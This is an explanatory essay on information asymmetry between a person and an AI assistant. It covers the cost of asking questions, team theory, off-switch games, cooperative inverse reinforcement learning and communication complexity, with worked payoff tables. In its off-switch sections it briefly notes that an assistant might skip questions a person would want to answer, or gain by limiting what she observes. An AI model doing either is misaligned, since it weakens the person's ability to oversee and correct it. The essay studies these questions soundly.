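# Information asymmetry in collaboration and the cost of equalising information between a human and an AI assistant

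## Two partners with one goal and different knowledge

Information asymmetry in collaboration occurs when two partners work toward the same result and each knows something relevant that the other does not. Economists have studied it among people and firms since the middle of the twentieth century. It also arises whenever a person gives a task to an AI assistant, because the person knows what the task is for and the assistant knows, or can quickly find out, the options. They would make the best choice if they pooled everything they knew, but telling, asking, reading and checking take time and attention, so at some point it is better to act on what they have already shared.

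Suppose a woman asks an assistant to book her a long weekend in Naples. Only she knows that she means Naples in Italy, that her father is coming and cannot manage stairs, and how much she would pay for an extra hour of sleep. Only the assistant knows today's fares and which hotels have rooms. As it works, it also learns things she doesn't know about its own actions, such as that it ruled out one hotel because of the cancellation terms. Neither knows whether the airport staff will strike. She may not have formed a preference yet on some points. *AcCoRD* (2026), a test of AI agents on shopping and travel tasks, includes preferences that emerge only during the conversation, so no opening question could elicit them.

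An AI assistant can misunderstand even which city a traveller means. Engadget's *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (2026) relays a law firm's example of an AI concierge that booked a non-refundable hotel in Naples, Florida, for a traveller who was flying to Italy. Asking the traveller which Naples they meant would have prevented the mistake.

### What a message is worth

Partners have a *common payoff* if they score every outcome the same way, so that neither gains by hiding anything. A *prior* is the set of probabilities that a partner assigns before receiving a message. The *expected payoff* of a plan is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. *Communication cost* is the total burden of an exchange on the partners, including time, attention, effort,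 delay and computation, measured in the same units as the payoff.

Suppose the choice in Naples comes down to two hotels, one in the old town and one beside the station. The traveller knows whether she leaves on an early train or a late one. The assistant knows whether the station hotel's price is low or high that night. Each partner's prior gives the other's fact even odds, and the two facts have nothing to do with each other, so all four cases are equally likely. The common payoff, in euros, looks like this:

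| Her train | Station hotel's price | Payoff, old-town hotel | Payoff, station hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | Low | 100 | 80 |
| Late | High | 100 | 50 |
| Early | Low | 40 | 80 |
| Early | High | 40 | 50 |

With both facts in hand, the assistant picks the better hotel in every row, for an average of (100 + 100 + 80 + 50) / 4 = 82.50. This is the *pooled result*, the highest expected payoff if both partners knew everything either of them knows. If the traveller says nothing, the assistant knows only the price. The old-town hotel is then worth 70 on average, so the assistant books the station hotel when the price is low (80) and the old-town hotel when it is high (70), for an average of 75. This is the *no-message result*, the highest expected payoff when each partner acts only on its own information, under a plan they agreed beforehand. The difference is 7.50, and the traveller can recover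 all of it by sending the assistant one bit, the answer to "early or late?"

Whether the assistant should ask depends on the cost. It should ask if the question and answer take up 2 euros' worth of her time, but not if she is in the middle of a job interview and the interruption costs 20. At a cost of 7, asking every time leaves an expected payoff of 75.50, barely better than never asking. But the answer is worth more when the price is low, where it raises the expected payoff from 80 to 90, than when the price is high, where it raises it from 70 to 75. So the assistant should ask on low-price nights and guess on high-price ones, which yields 76.50 on average after paying for the questions. It will book the wrong hotel on a high-price night when she has an early train, but the risk is worth taking because asking on high-price nights costs 7 and gains only 5 on average.

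Partners should keep exchanging information as long as the expected gain in their joint result exceeds the cost of the exchange. Not knowing something is therefore not enough reason to ask. If the old-town hotel were better in all four rows, asking about the train would have a cost and no benefit. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around this point in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*. On their account, an agent should act when one action is acceptable under every preference the person might have, ask when each preference has a feasible option but no single action suits them all, and propose a change to the request when nothing feasible satisfies it. Even when no action suits every preference, guessing can be better than asking if the question costs more than its expected gain, as it does on the high-price nights.

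The partners can always choose one of two extremes: reveal everything or send nothing. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) points out that full disclosure is useful and easy to compute but can take arbitrarily more bits than necessary, while silence is brief but may lead to poor decisions. In one of the paper's examples, a physician and a diagnostic model have different evidence about the same patient. They need to choose a good treatment after a short exchange, but neither needs to be able to reconstruct everything the other saw.

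The burden of sharing information can be large in practice. For Afar's *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents*, a journalist asked Google's Gemini agent for a nonstop flight from Washington to Cancún, with specific dates and bag rules. The agent took 21 minutes to find a $767 fare, stopped for the passenger's details, and stopped again for permission to buy. Much of the delay came from clicking through web pages rather than from communication. But the stops also meant that the traveller had to stay on hand to answer and could not leave the agent to work in the background. Google's ordinary conversational search found a flight $138 cheaper in under ten seconds and left the booking to the journalist.

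### Objective and normative information

In an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell distinguished two kinds of information. *Objective information* is about how the world will unfold, perhaps in response to different actions, and *normative information* is about how to value the possibilities. For example, it is objective information that the traveller's father cannot climb stairs, and normative information that she would rather pay 60 euros more than share a bathroom.

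An assistant can collect objective information from many places, but normative information about this trip has to come from the traveller, through her words, her behaviour or the record of her past choices. Hadfield-Menell argued that people can convey only a limited amount of normative information. Specifying a system completely means specifying the correct action for every observation it could ever make. Nobody can do that, because people can consider only so many options and some situations are too unfamiliar to imagine without first living through them. There will therefore always be cases that the traveller's instructions do not cover. Hadfield-Menell concluded that the less information a machine has about the goal, the more it should hold back in certain respects, such as how quickly it changes the world.

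Language does not remove the limit, because the person still has to think of the cases she needs to describe. Hadfield-Menell granted to Filan that when a person and a machine share a code for preferences, she can transmit an effectively arbitrary amount of information. But if the machine decodes her symbols differently from how she encoded them, there is no bound on how badly it may perform. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, add that people may lack adequate conscious access to their own preferences, and being able to send more information does not solve that problem.

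A better reply is that people need not go case by case. If a traveller mentions that her father is 81, a sensible assistant can infer something about stairs, late arrivals and noisy streets. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* similarly advises customers to explain what the work is for, because that helps the model in situations that explicit constraints don't cover. This seems right, and it weakens Hadfield-Menell's argument without defeating it, because a general remark helps only where the assistant's prior already connects it to the case at hand. Filan observed that a reasoner can recover from a prior that is off by a factor of two, but not from one that leaves out the true hypothesis. Hadfield-Menell's example was a social network whose system measures how much people engage with the site but not how much they regret it, and more data on engagement would not supply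 the missing measure.

### Rivals, experts and friendly partners

The term "information asymmetry" is more familiar from cases where interests conflict. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines it broadly, as a situation in which interacting agents have different levels of information relevant to a joint action, and illustrates it with the sale of a used car. The seller knows the car's condition and the buyer does not. The owner of a bad car would describe it in the same words as the owner of a good one, so the buyer cannot rely on the description, and a sale that would benefit both sides may fall through. Easier communication would not solve this, because the buyer would still not know whether to trust the seller. The traveller, by contrast, has no reason to lie to her assistant about her train.

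Partners who share a goal can still have trouble sharing information. Hammond and colleagues name constraints of space, when the information is too complex for the channel, and of time, when the partners must decide before they can send it all. Dafoe and colleagues describe the obstacles in more detail. Partners first need common ground, which is background knowledge that both have and know they share. Without it, every signal is meaningless. Building it takes effort but makes later communication easier, and how much they need depends on the use. Scuba divers can manage with a small set of unambiguous hand signs, but a far wider range of joint activity calls for an open-ended language such as American Sign Language. Channels also differ in bandwidth, the amount of information they carry in a given time. Speech carries far less than people perceive and think, so speakers have to compress.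 Another difference is latency, the delay between sending and receiving. A message between Earth and Mars takes between 3 and 23 minutes, so NASA's engineers give the Perseverance rover high-level guidance and let it make some navigation decisions itself.

Hammond and colleagues expect strategic reasons for keeping information private to become the more important limit as AI systems become more capable. That is plausible for agents that represent different people. For one person and her own assistant, it depends on whether the two have a common payoff, an assumption that is sometimes doubtful. Lola, the travel assistant in the Engadget article, is backed by Booking.com, and its launch partners include several of Booking's own brands, so a traveller might reasonably wonder whether it ranks hotels as she would.

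Partners can also differ in skill while having the same information. A novice and a grandmaster looking at the same chessboard see the same pieces. Hadfield-Menell described to Filan a similar assistance problem, in which the person has not yet learned what she likes. At the start, she and the machine have similar information but "different computation abilities". The weaker partner lacks reasoning ability, and more facts would not make up for it. Once work begins, a difference in skill can also become a difference in information. When the grandmaster has found the winning move, or the assistant has compared four hundred itineraries, that partner has a finding the other lacks and must decide whether to share it.

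### From Hayek to language-model agents

*The Use of Knowledge in Society*, by the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), is the classic account of why pooling all information is the wrong goal. Hayek argued that running an economy would be a problem of pure logic if one mind had all the relevant information, but no mind ever does. A panel of experts may have the best scientific knowledge, but almost everyone knows something nobody else does about what Hayek called "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. This knowledge changes from day to day, and it cannot reach a central planner as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together items whose differences may matter to the decision.

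Hayek concluded that such decisions should go to the "man on the spot", who already has the local facts. But that man still needs some outside information to fit his plans to everybody else's, and Hayek uses the example of tin to show how little is enough. If a source of tin disappears, or somebody finds a new use for the metal, the users of tin don't need to know which of these happened. They only need to know that they should economise on tin, and a higher price is enough for that. Tens of thousands of people then adjust in the right direction, though perhaps only a handful know the cause.

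Much of this carries over to the traveller and her assistant. They can pass knowledge to whoever is making the decision, or leave the decision to whoever has the knowledge. Either way, they can communicate much less than the full set of facts. Hayek also included normative information, since he wrote of ends "whose relative importance only these individuals know". The price system does not carry over, because two partners planning a weekend have no market to condense their circumstances into a number. They have to work out for themselves what is worth saying.

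From the 1950s to the 1970s, the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, among others, developed team theory, the mathematics of groups whose members share one payoff but observe different things. In assistance games, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues began to formalise in 2016, the team is a person and a machine, and only the person knows the goal.

In late 2026 the machine is usually a language-model agent that can carry out tasks lasting days. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a system that fills routine gaps from context, asks when the answer could change the outcome, and meanwhile continues with work that does not depend on the reply. This description of good conduct comes close to the relation between gain and cost above.

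Even a more capable model cannot know a preference that the person has not expressed and that has left no trace. In *TREK* (2026), a test of trip planning, stronger models inferred a broader range of unstated needs from a description of the traveller, but such inference requires some evidence. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 models 3,600 hotel-booking tasks without telling them how to weigh price against quality. More capable models chose more consistently, but capability did not predict whether they favoured price or quality. At a nightly rate of $250, GPT-5.4's choices implied that one more point of review score was worth $107, while those of GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in the same family, implied $500. Newer models may weigh the two differently. If a traveller doesn't say how to make the trade-off, the model uses its own weighting, and greater general capability does not bring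 that weighting closer to the traveller's.

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what an agent can infer from what it has to ask. The researchers gave seven agents a simulated user's phone, a history of 3,051 past events and 130 incomplete requests. An agent could identify the user's usual restaurant from the history, for example, but only the user could supply the size of tomorrow's party. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, scored 91.6% on carrying out the required actions but got only 47.7% of the tasks entirely right. It met 76.3% of the criteria that depended on the history and 51.3% of those that depended on asking, and it requested 44.2% of the details that only the user had. Newer models may well ask more often. They will still have to ask for those details, because human reviewers checked that the details could not be worked out from the history.

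## How well the pair can do by acting on what each knows

In the Naples example only the assistant could act, so the traveller's knowledge was useless until she sent it. When both partners can act, a good plan lets each of them use some of what they know without sending a message. Marschak and Radner's team theory measures how much such a plan can achieve.

Their basic problem begins with a *state*, S, which covers everything relevant that might be true. Both partners have the same prior over the possible states. The person observes X and the assistant observes Y, and either observation may reveal something about the state without settling it. A *rule* assigns an action to every observation that a partner might make. If the person follows the rule f and the assistant follows the rule g, both receive the payoff u(S, f(X), g(Y)). They choose f and g together before either has observed anything,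 and then they act separately. The most they can expect is

No-message result = max over f and g of E[ u(S, f(X), g(Y)) ]

where E stands for the expected value. If they could see both observations before choosing their actions, a and b, they could expect

Pooled result = E[ max over a and b of E[ u(S, a, b) | X, Y ] ]

where the bar means "given". In the second formula, each action can respond to both observations instead of only one. The pooled result is never the lower of the two, because partners who knew both observations could still do what f and g prescribe. Neither formula requires anyone to know S itself, so pooling would not protect the traveller from a strike that neither partner could foresee.

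Choosing at random between definite plans does not help either. The expected score is an average of the scores of those plans, so the best of them does at least as well.

### The File Deletion Game

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example small enough to solve by hand. A person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, with even odds, and only she knows which. The assistant has a piece of code for the job. It is equally likely to be legacy code, which works on version 1.0, or modern code, which works on version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. The assistant can run the code, drop it, or ask the person, who then approves or refuses. The question does not tell her which type of code it is. Dropping the code pays 0, and running it pays as follows:

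| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code on the newer one merely fails to delete anything. All four cases are equally likely.

An assistant that never asks should run legacy code, which gains 1 on average, and may as well drop modern code, which averages 0. If it always asks, the person has to answer without knowing whether the code is legacy or modern. She refuses on version 1.0, where running the code would lose 1 on average, and approves on version 2.0, where it would gain 2. The partners do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, while she answers as before.

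| Plan | When the code runs | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant decides alone | Legacy code, on either version | (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.50 |
| Assistant always asks | Either code, on version 2.0 | (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.00 |
| Assistant asks only about modern code | Legacy code on either version, modern code on version 2.0 | (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75 |
| Partners pool what they know | Whenever code and version match | (3 + 5) / 4 = 2.00 |

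No plan without messages scores above 1.75, so the loss from separate knowledge is 0.25. All of this loss comes from the case in which the assistant runs legacy code on version 2.0, and a single bit from the person would recover it. Pooling gains at least 1 over either of the two simplest policies, never asking and always asking. Three quarters of that gain can be achieved without pooling by dividing the decisions sensibly, so comparing pooling only with those two policies overstates its benefit.

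### When each rule suits the other but the plan is poor

Suppose the partners follow a different routine. The assistant asks about legacy code and always drops modern code. The person approves if the version is 1.0 and refuses if it is 2.0. The code then runs only when it is legacy code and the version is 1.0, for an expected payoff of 3/4 = 0.75.

Neither partner can improve on this alone. The person is only asked about legacy code, and she already approves it exactly when it works. If the assistant ran legacy code without asking, it would score 1 on average, compared with 1.5 for asking. If it asked about modern code, she would approve it on version 1.0, and it would crash her computer. Running modern code without asking averages 0, which is no better than dropping it. The pair can get from 0.75 to 1.75 only if both partners change their rules at the same time.

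In *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025) call a plan *person-by-person optimal* if no partner can improve the result by changing only their own rule, and *globally optimal* if no other plan does better. Every globally optimal plan is person-by-person optimal, but the 0.75 routine is person-by-person optimal without being globally optimal. A person and an assistant who adapt to each other by trial and error could therefore settle into habits that neither can improve alone, yet earn less than half of what they could.

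Radner identified a class of problems in which a plan that no partner can improve alone is also the best plan overall. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) restates the theorem. Roughly, it applies when the partners choose quantities, their shared loss is a smooth, bowl-shaped function of all their actions together, and some further conditions hold. The partners cannot get stuck at a worse plan because a bowl has only one bottom. The theorem does not cover the File Deletion Game, where the code either runs or does not.

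### Who should make the decision

Garber and colleagues' paper is more broadly about whether an assistant will let a person switch it off. Running the code without asking represents acting before she can intervene, and asking represents *deferring*, or leaving the decision to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published an earlier off-switch game in 2017, in which the person knew everything the assistant knew and also knew her own preferences. If she was rational, the assistant could always defer to her without loss.

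Garber and colleagues prove a more general version. If the person, having made her own observation, would learn nothing more about the state from the assistant's, then some optimal plan has the assistant always defer, even if there is a great deal that neither of them knows. If the assistant instead knows everything relevant that the person knows, some optimal plan has it never defer.

If either partner can report its whole observation, the other can make every decision. This is awkward for anyone who wants people to keep the final say, because a person who tells the assistant everything she observed has, within the model, removed the reason to consult her.

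More information never lowers the best joint payoff, because the partner who receives it can ignore it. A wider choice of messages never lowers it either, because the pair can still use any plan that worked with fewer messages. Both results assume that the partners follow an optimal plan and that each understands the other's decision rule. If the person ignores what the assistant's decision to ask reveals, better information can lead her to give worse answers, and the pair may get a lower payoff. An assistant could then gain by limiting what the person observes.

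### Why better information can lead to fewer questions

An assistant can always defer to a person who knows everything it knows. It is tempting to infer that it should defer more as she learns more. Garber and colleagues refute this with a second file game. The person's system is now version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, the code is of type A or type B, and all six combinations are equally likely. Running the code pays:

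| Her system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first she can see only the first digit of her version number. If it is a 1, running either type of code loses money on average, so she refuses. If it is a 2, she approves. The assistant asks about both types, and the pair earn (3 + 3) / 6 = 1. Pooling their information would add nothing, because even together they could not tell version 1.0 from version 1.1.

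Once she learns the full version number, the new optimal plan is for the assistant to run type A code without asking and ask only about type B. She refuses on version 1.0 and approves on the other two. Type A contributes 1 − 2 + 3 and type B contributes 3 + 3, for an average of 8/6, or about 1.33. If the assistant kept asking about both types, the pair could average at most 7/6, because she would have to give the same answer for both. Refusing on version 1.0 would prevent a crash with type B but also block type A code worth 1.

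She knows more, the pair earn more, and the assistant asks less, but the loss from separate knowledge also grows. With the full version number, pooling would yield (1 + 3 + 3 + 3) / 6, or about 1.67, so the partners now fall 0.33 short of the pooled result, which they matched before. A growing gap between the two results therefore doesn't mean that the partners are doing worse.

Making the assistant less informed can also make it defer less often. Garber and colleagues describe a bug-fixing assistant that can tell whether a program has few, some or many bugs. It asks the programmer unless there are many, and the pair earn 11/6. If it can no longer tell "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few. In this example the pair also do worse, earning 5/3.

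The example with a limited channel is more extreme. The assistant's observation can take three values, two of them rare. If the assistant can send no message, it always defers, and the pair's payoff is 7.5. If it can choose between two messages, the pair do best when it uses them to tell the person which rare case has come up and acts on its own in the common case. The payoff rises to 9.75, and the rare cases can be as improbable as one likes, so the assistant almost never defers. With a third message, it can report its observation in full and always defer again, which raises the payoff to 10.25.

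In each of these examples, information changes the set of cases in which the partners can make the code run. The best newly available set may take more or fewer questions to reach.

In two of the three examples the assistant defers less and the person is better off, but Garber and colleagues note that the payoff function may be only the closest approximation to what she acts to maximise, and may leave out things she cares about. The assistant could then skip a question she would have wanted to answer because it judges the answer not valuable enough. This is a serious concern where normative information is missing, since that judgement relies on the same incomplete payoff. However, Garber and colleagues built these examples to show what is possible, and they leave open how often such cases arise in practice. Their model also has a single round, a rational person and no penalty for asking questions.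 The results refute the claim that informing people always makes assistants more deferential, but do not establish that it usually makes them less so.

### Actions that carry information

In the File Deletion Game, the assistant never asks about legacy code, so when it asks a question the person can infer that the code is modern. She would give the same answers without this inference, but in another of Garber and colleagues' examples such an inference matters. The person and the assistant each see their own number, which is 1 or 2 with even odds. Acting scores 2 if the numbers differ and −1 if they match. The best plan is for the assistant to act if it sees a 1 and ask if it sees a 2, and for the person to approve only if she sees a 1. If she sees a 2 and receives a question, she knows that the numbers match, and refuses. This plan scores 0.75 on average. If she ignored what the question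 revealed, she would always approve, since acting scores 0.5 on average, and the pair would average only 0.5.

The pair would earn 1 if the person saw only whether the numbers differed and the assistant saw nothing. They would have less information in total, but the person would have the one useful fact. For this reason, the theorem that more information never hurts covers only changes in which noise blurs each partner's observation separately, apart from any coin tosses they share. It does not cover a change that combines two observations and gives the result to one partner.

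In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published a problem in which an action can convey nearly everything a message would. Two controllers try to bring a number to zero. The first sees the number exactly and can shift it. The second sees the shifted number with random noise added and can shift it again. The pair's penalty is k² times the square of the first shift, plus the square of the final number. The second shift carries no penalty. In the standard version the original number comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 5, the noise has standard deviation 1, and k is 0.2. If the second controller also knew the original number, the penalty would be zero, because the first could do nothing and the second could cancel the number exactly.

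With a single controller, problems of this type have linear solutions, in which each shift is proportional to what the controller sees. Witsenhausen's problem became known as a counterexample because linear rules do badly in it. Zhu and Başar (2026), in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*, put the cost of the best linear rules at 0.96, barely less than the 0.9615 that results if the first controller does nothing. The pair does much better if the first controller moves every positive number to +4 and every negative number to −4. This makes the number easy to read rather than small, because the second controller has to work out only the sign, which the noise very rarely obscures. The shifts add about 0.363 to the cost and the occasional misreading adds at most 0.011, for a total below 0.375. With the best choice of distance, and a second controller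 that hedges when the reading is close to zero, the cost falls to about 0.365.

Radner's theorem does not rule this out, although the costs are quadratic. Telsang and colleagues explain that the classical theory of teams assumes that no member's rule affects what another member observes. But in Witsenhausen's problem, the first controller's shift changes what the second one observes.

Nobody has yet found the exact optimum for the standard version, and Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, show why it is so hard to find. They worked out exactly when linear rules are best. If the original number has a standard deviation of 0.5 or less, linear rules are best at any positive k. At a standard deviation of 5, k must be at least about 1.98, roughly ten times the standard value. When k is below the boundary, every optimal rule for the first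 controller is nonlinear, and none is a "tame" function, a broad class that includes every function definable by polynomial equations and inequalities. As the original number grows, the ratio of its new position to its old one keeps fluctuating instead of approaching a limit. The result concerns exact solutions, so simple rules may still come very close to the optimum.

The choice of rules to consider can therefore distort an estimate of the loss from separate knowledge. The pooled cost here is zero, so this loss is at most 0.365. Considering only proportional responses would give an estimate of 0.96, more than two and a half times that bound.

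### Learning the goal by watching

A person who works alongside an assistant also sends signals by acting. In their 2016 work on assistance games, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this as *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a goal from behaviour. In the cooperative version, the person knows that the assistant is watching and wants it to succeed. At each step, both see the current state of the task, s, and choose actions, a_H for the person and a_R for the assistant. Both then receive the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where θ encodes the goal, which only the person knows at the start. The assistant gains by inferring θ from her actions, and she may gain by making θ clear, even if that is not the quickest way to do the work.

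According to the result on who should decide, an assistant in this position could leave every decision to her. But she can do only so much at once, and the assistant is useful because it can do part of the work while she does the rest.

Planning over many steps is extremely hard when both partners have private observations. The general model is the *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, in which the state changes at each step in response to everyone's actions and each agent sees only its own observations. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002), Bernstein, Givan, Immerman and Zilberstein proved that finding an optimal plan for a fixed number of steps is NEXP-complete, even for two agents. NEXP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and no algorithm can solve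 every instance of one in polynomial time.

Finding the best pair of rules becomes harder as the number of possible rules grows. In the File Deletion Game, the assistant has nine rules and the person has four, so anyone can check all 36 pairs by hand. If each partner made one of two observations in each of ten rounds, each could end up with any of 1,024 histories. A rule that chose between two final actions for each history could then take 2^1,024 forms, and the value of each would depend on the other partner's rule. Garber and colleagues show that finding an optimal pair of rules is NP-hard even for single-round games, so those games are also hard to solve when they are large.

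Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is easier because only the person has private information, namely her goal. Both partners see the state of the task and each other's actions, so she can work out exactly what the assistant believes about her goal. The pair can then plan as if a single planner, who sees only what they both see, gave the assistant an action and the person a list of instructions of the form "if your goal is θ, do this". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this idea to reduce the problem to one with a single agent that cannot see the whole state. Such problems are still hard, and the list of instructions grows with the number of possible goals, but the partners avoid the regress of each guessing what the other has privately seen.

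The reduction fails if the assistant has private information of its own, such as the type of code in the File Deletion Game or the fares in the Naples example. Many language-model agents do, because they search, read files and run programs out of the user's sight. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning describes these agents well only if the user sees what they find.

Another way to get a single-agent problem is to hold the person's rule fixed and look for the assistant's best response. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) does this in a version of the building game Minecraft. The person sees a blueprint of a house and the assistant does not. They build on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, gaining a point for each correct placement or removal and losing one for each mistake. There are more than 10^400 possible goals, whereas earlier studies of assistance games had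 fewer than 20. They don't exchange words, so the assistant has to infer the house from what the person builds. Some work, such as digging out the foundation, requires little knowledge of the goal, while the final decorations require a lot.

PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed at this. Early in training, the clearest pattern in the rewards was that placing a block was usually a mistake, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing. The researchers concluded that PPO failed because it had to learn to predict the goal and to act on the prediction at the same time, from a very noisy signal. AssistanceZero separates the two tasks. A neural network estimates, from the history of the game, which block belongs at each location and what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, then uses these estimates to compare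 possible actions. With the same simulated person, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house, compared with 7.2% for the best version of PPO.

The assistant's best response depends on what the person does, so the simulated person has to behave realistically. After three minutes working alone, real players had finished 25% of a house. Simulated players trained purely to maximise the reward had finished about 80%, and one trained purely to imitate people had finished 9%. A simulated player that combined imitation with planning reached 26%, and the researchers used it to train their final assistant. Working alone, this player completed 90.0% of the house in 245 actions, each placing or removing a block. With the AssistanceZero assistant, it completed 92.6% in 179 actions. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert's help saved it only about four actions.

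Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than on their own. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human helper. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After a player removed one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them. By correcting a mistake, the player repairs the house and gives the assistant information about the goal in a single action.

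The experiment is good evidence that an assistant can extract useful information about a complicated goal from ordinary work. It is weaker evidence of how close the pair came to the pooled result, because the researchers did not test an AI assistant that could see the blueprint. They also did not look for the best joint plan, but optimised the assistant against a fixed model of how people build. A player who deliberately laid out the corners of the house first, for example, might have got more help from an assistant that could interpret them as a signal.

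## How many bits a good joint decision needs

A player who starts a house by laying out its corners is using the blocks to send a message. Partners who can exchange words or symbols can more directly approach the result they would get by pooling their information. The mathematical theory of how much they must exchange began in 1979, when the computer scientist Andrew Yao asked how many bits two parties must send each other to compute a function of two inputs if each party holds only one. The theory counts the bits they exchange and ignores the computation each party does alone. The *communication complexity* of a function is the number of bits that the best procedure needs on the inputs that require the most.

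Two parties can compute some functions of their combined information by exchanging very few bits. They can find out whether the sum of their numbers is odd by sending one bit each, however long the numbers are. Most functions have no such shortcut. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), points out that if each party holds n bits and the function is chosen at random, they have to exchange on the order of n bits even to approximate its value to within a tenth.

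Partners can usually make a good joint decision without sharing everything they know. Suppose a person and her assistant each have a copy of the same document, with a revision number between 1 and 1,000,000. They know that the copies are either identical or one revision apart, and they have to decide whether to synchronise them. Sending her full revision number would take 20 bits, but she only needs to send one bit, for whether it is odd or even. Numbers that differ by at most one are equal exactly when both are odd or both are even, so the assistant can check her bit against its own number and decide correctly every time. One bit is enough because they already know that the copies are at most one revision apart. If any two revisions could occur together, they would need about 20 bits to be certain.

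Bedaywi and colleagues study an abstract version of this problem, which turns Yao's question into one about payoffs. In their *communication game*, the person and the assistant each make a private observation, and both know the joint prior over the possible pairs. They send bits back and forth. A third party, who has seen neither observation but hears the whole conversation, then chooses an action, and everyone receives the same payoff. CC_α(G) is the smallest number of bits they need to reach an expected payoff of at least α in the game G. It is measured by the longest conversation a procedure can produce, and doesn't include the difficulty of finding the procedure. If the best expected payoff with both observations pooled is still below α, CC_α(G) is infinite.

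The third party takes the action, which keeps communicating separate from acting. If one of the partners acts instead, the pair can save at most the number of bits needed to name an action, which is one bit for two actions, two bits for four, and so on.

### Cutting the table into rectangles

A table can represent every possible situation, with a row for each observation the person might have made and a column for each the assistant might have made. A bit from the person rules out some of the rows, and a bit from the assistant rules out some of the columns. The remaining cells always form a *rectangle*, meaning every combination of some set of rows with some set of columns, whether or not they are adjacent. The third party has to choose a single action for the whole rectangle. Each bit can at most double the number of rectangles, so a conversation of k bits divides the table into at most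 2^k of them.

In the File Deletion Game, legacy code suits version 1.0 and modern code suits version 2.0. Suppose a technician decides whether to run the code without knowing its type or the version. The payoffs are the same as before.

| Rectangles | Best way to cut the table | Longest conversation | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No cut, always run the code | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| 2 | By version | 1 bit | 1.00 |
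| 3 | By type of code, then by version if the code is modern | 2 bits | 1.75 |
| 4 | Every cell separate | 2 bits | 2.00 |

The technician needs all four rectangles to reach the pooled result, because the two cells in which the code should run lie on a diagonal, and any rectangle that contains both also contains the two cells in which it should not run. CC_α(G) is therefore 0 for α ≤ 0.5, 1 for 0.5 < α ≤ 1, and 2 for 1 < α ≤ 2. If the assistant decides instead, one bit from the person is enough for a payoff of 2, because the assistant already knows the type of code.

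Cutting the table into three rectangles gives the plan in which the assistant asks only about modern code. The assistant reports the type, and the person speaks only if it is modern, so the conversation takes 1.5 bits on average. CC_α(G) doesn't reflect this average because it counts the bits in the longest conversation. The average may matter more to a person who answers questions all day.

### Finding a short procedure

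A short procedure may exist without anyone knowing what it is. A partner with only 100 possible observations has 2^100, or about 10^30, ways to assign a one-bit message to each, which is too many to try.

Bedaywi and colleagues prove that the partners can avoid this search if they accept a slightly lower payoff. For any achievable target α and any shortfall ε, their algorithm finds a procedure with an expected payoff of at least α − ε. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in 1/ε and in the numbers of observations and actions. The procedure it finds uses at most 2^O(CC_α(G))/ε² bits, where the O stands for a constant factor. This bound does not depend on how many observations are possible.

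The algorithm works by *coarsening*, which means grouping observations that the partners can afford to treat alike:

1. Put all the observations in one group. For each action, replace the payoff in every cell with the average over the whole table.
2. Look for an action and a rectangle for which these averages are badly wrong. The test is whether the total error over the rectangle, with each cell weighted by its probability, exceeds a tolerance τ.
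3. Split the rows according to whether they belong to that rectangle, do the same with the columns, and recompute the averages within each of the resulting blocks.
4. Repeat until no rectangle fails the test.

Each partner then reports which side of each split its observation falls on, and the third party takes the action with the highest average payoff in that block.

One split is enough for the revision numbers. At first, the averaged table gives the action "leave the copies alone" the same middling payoff in every cell, which is badly wrong for the rectangle of even rows and odd columns, where the copies always differ. After the algorithm splits both lists into odd and even, the averages are exactly right, and each partner sends one bit.

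Each split raises the average squared payoff in the averaged table by at least a fixed multiple of τ², and that average can never exceed the average squared payoff in the original table, so the algorithm stops after at most order 1/τ² splits. Finding the worst rectangle at each step would be intractable, but a rectangle at least a fixed fraction as bad is enough, and a known method finds one quickly.

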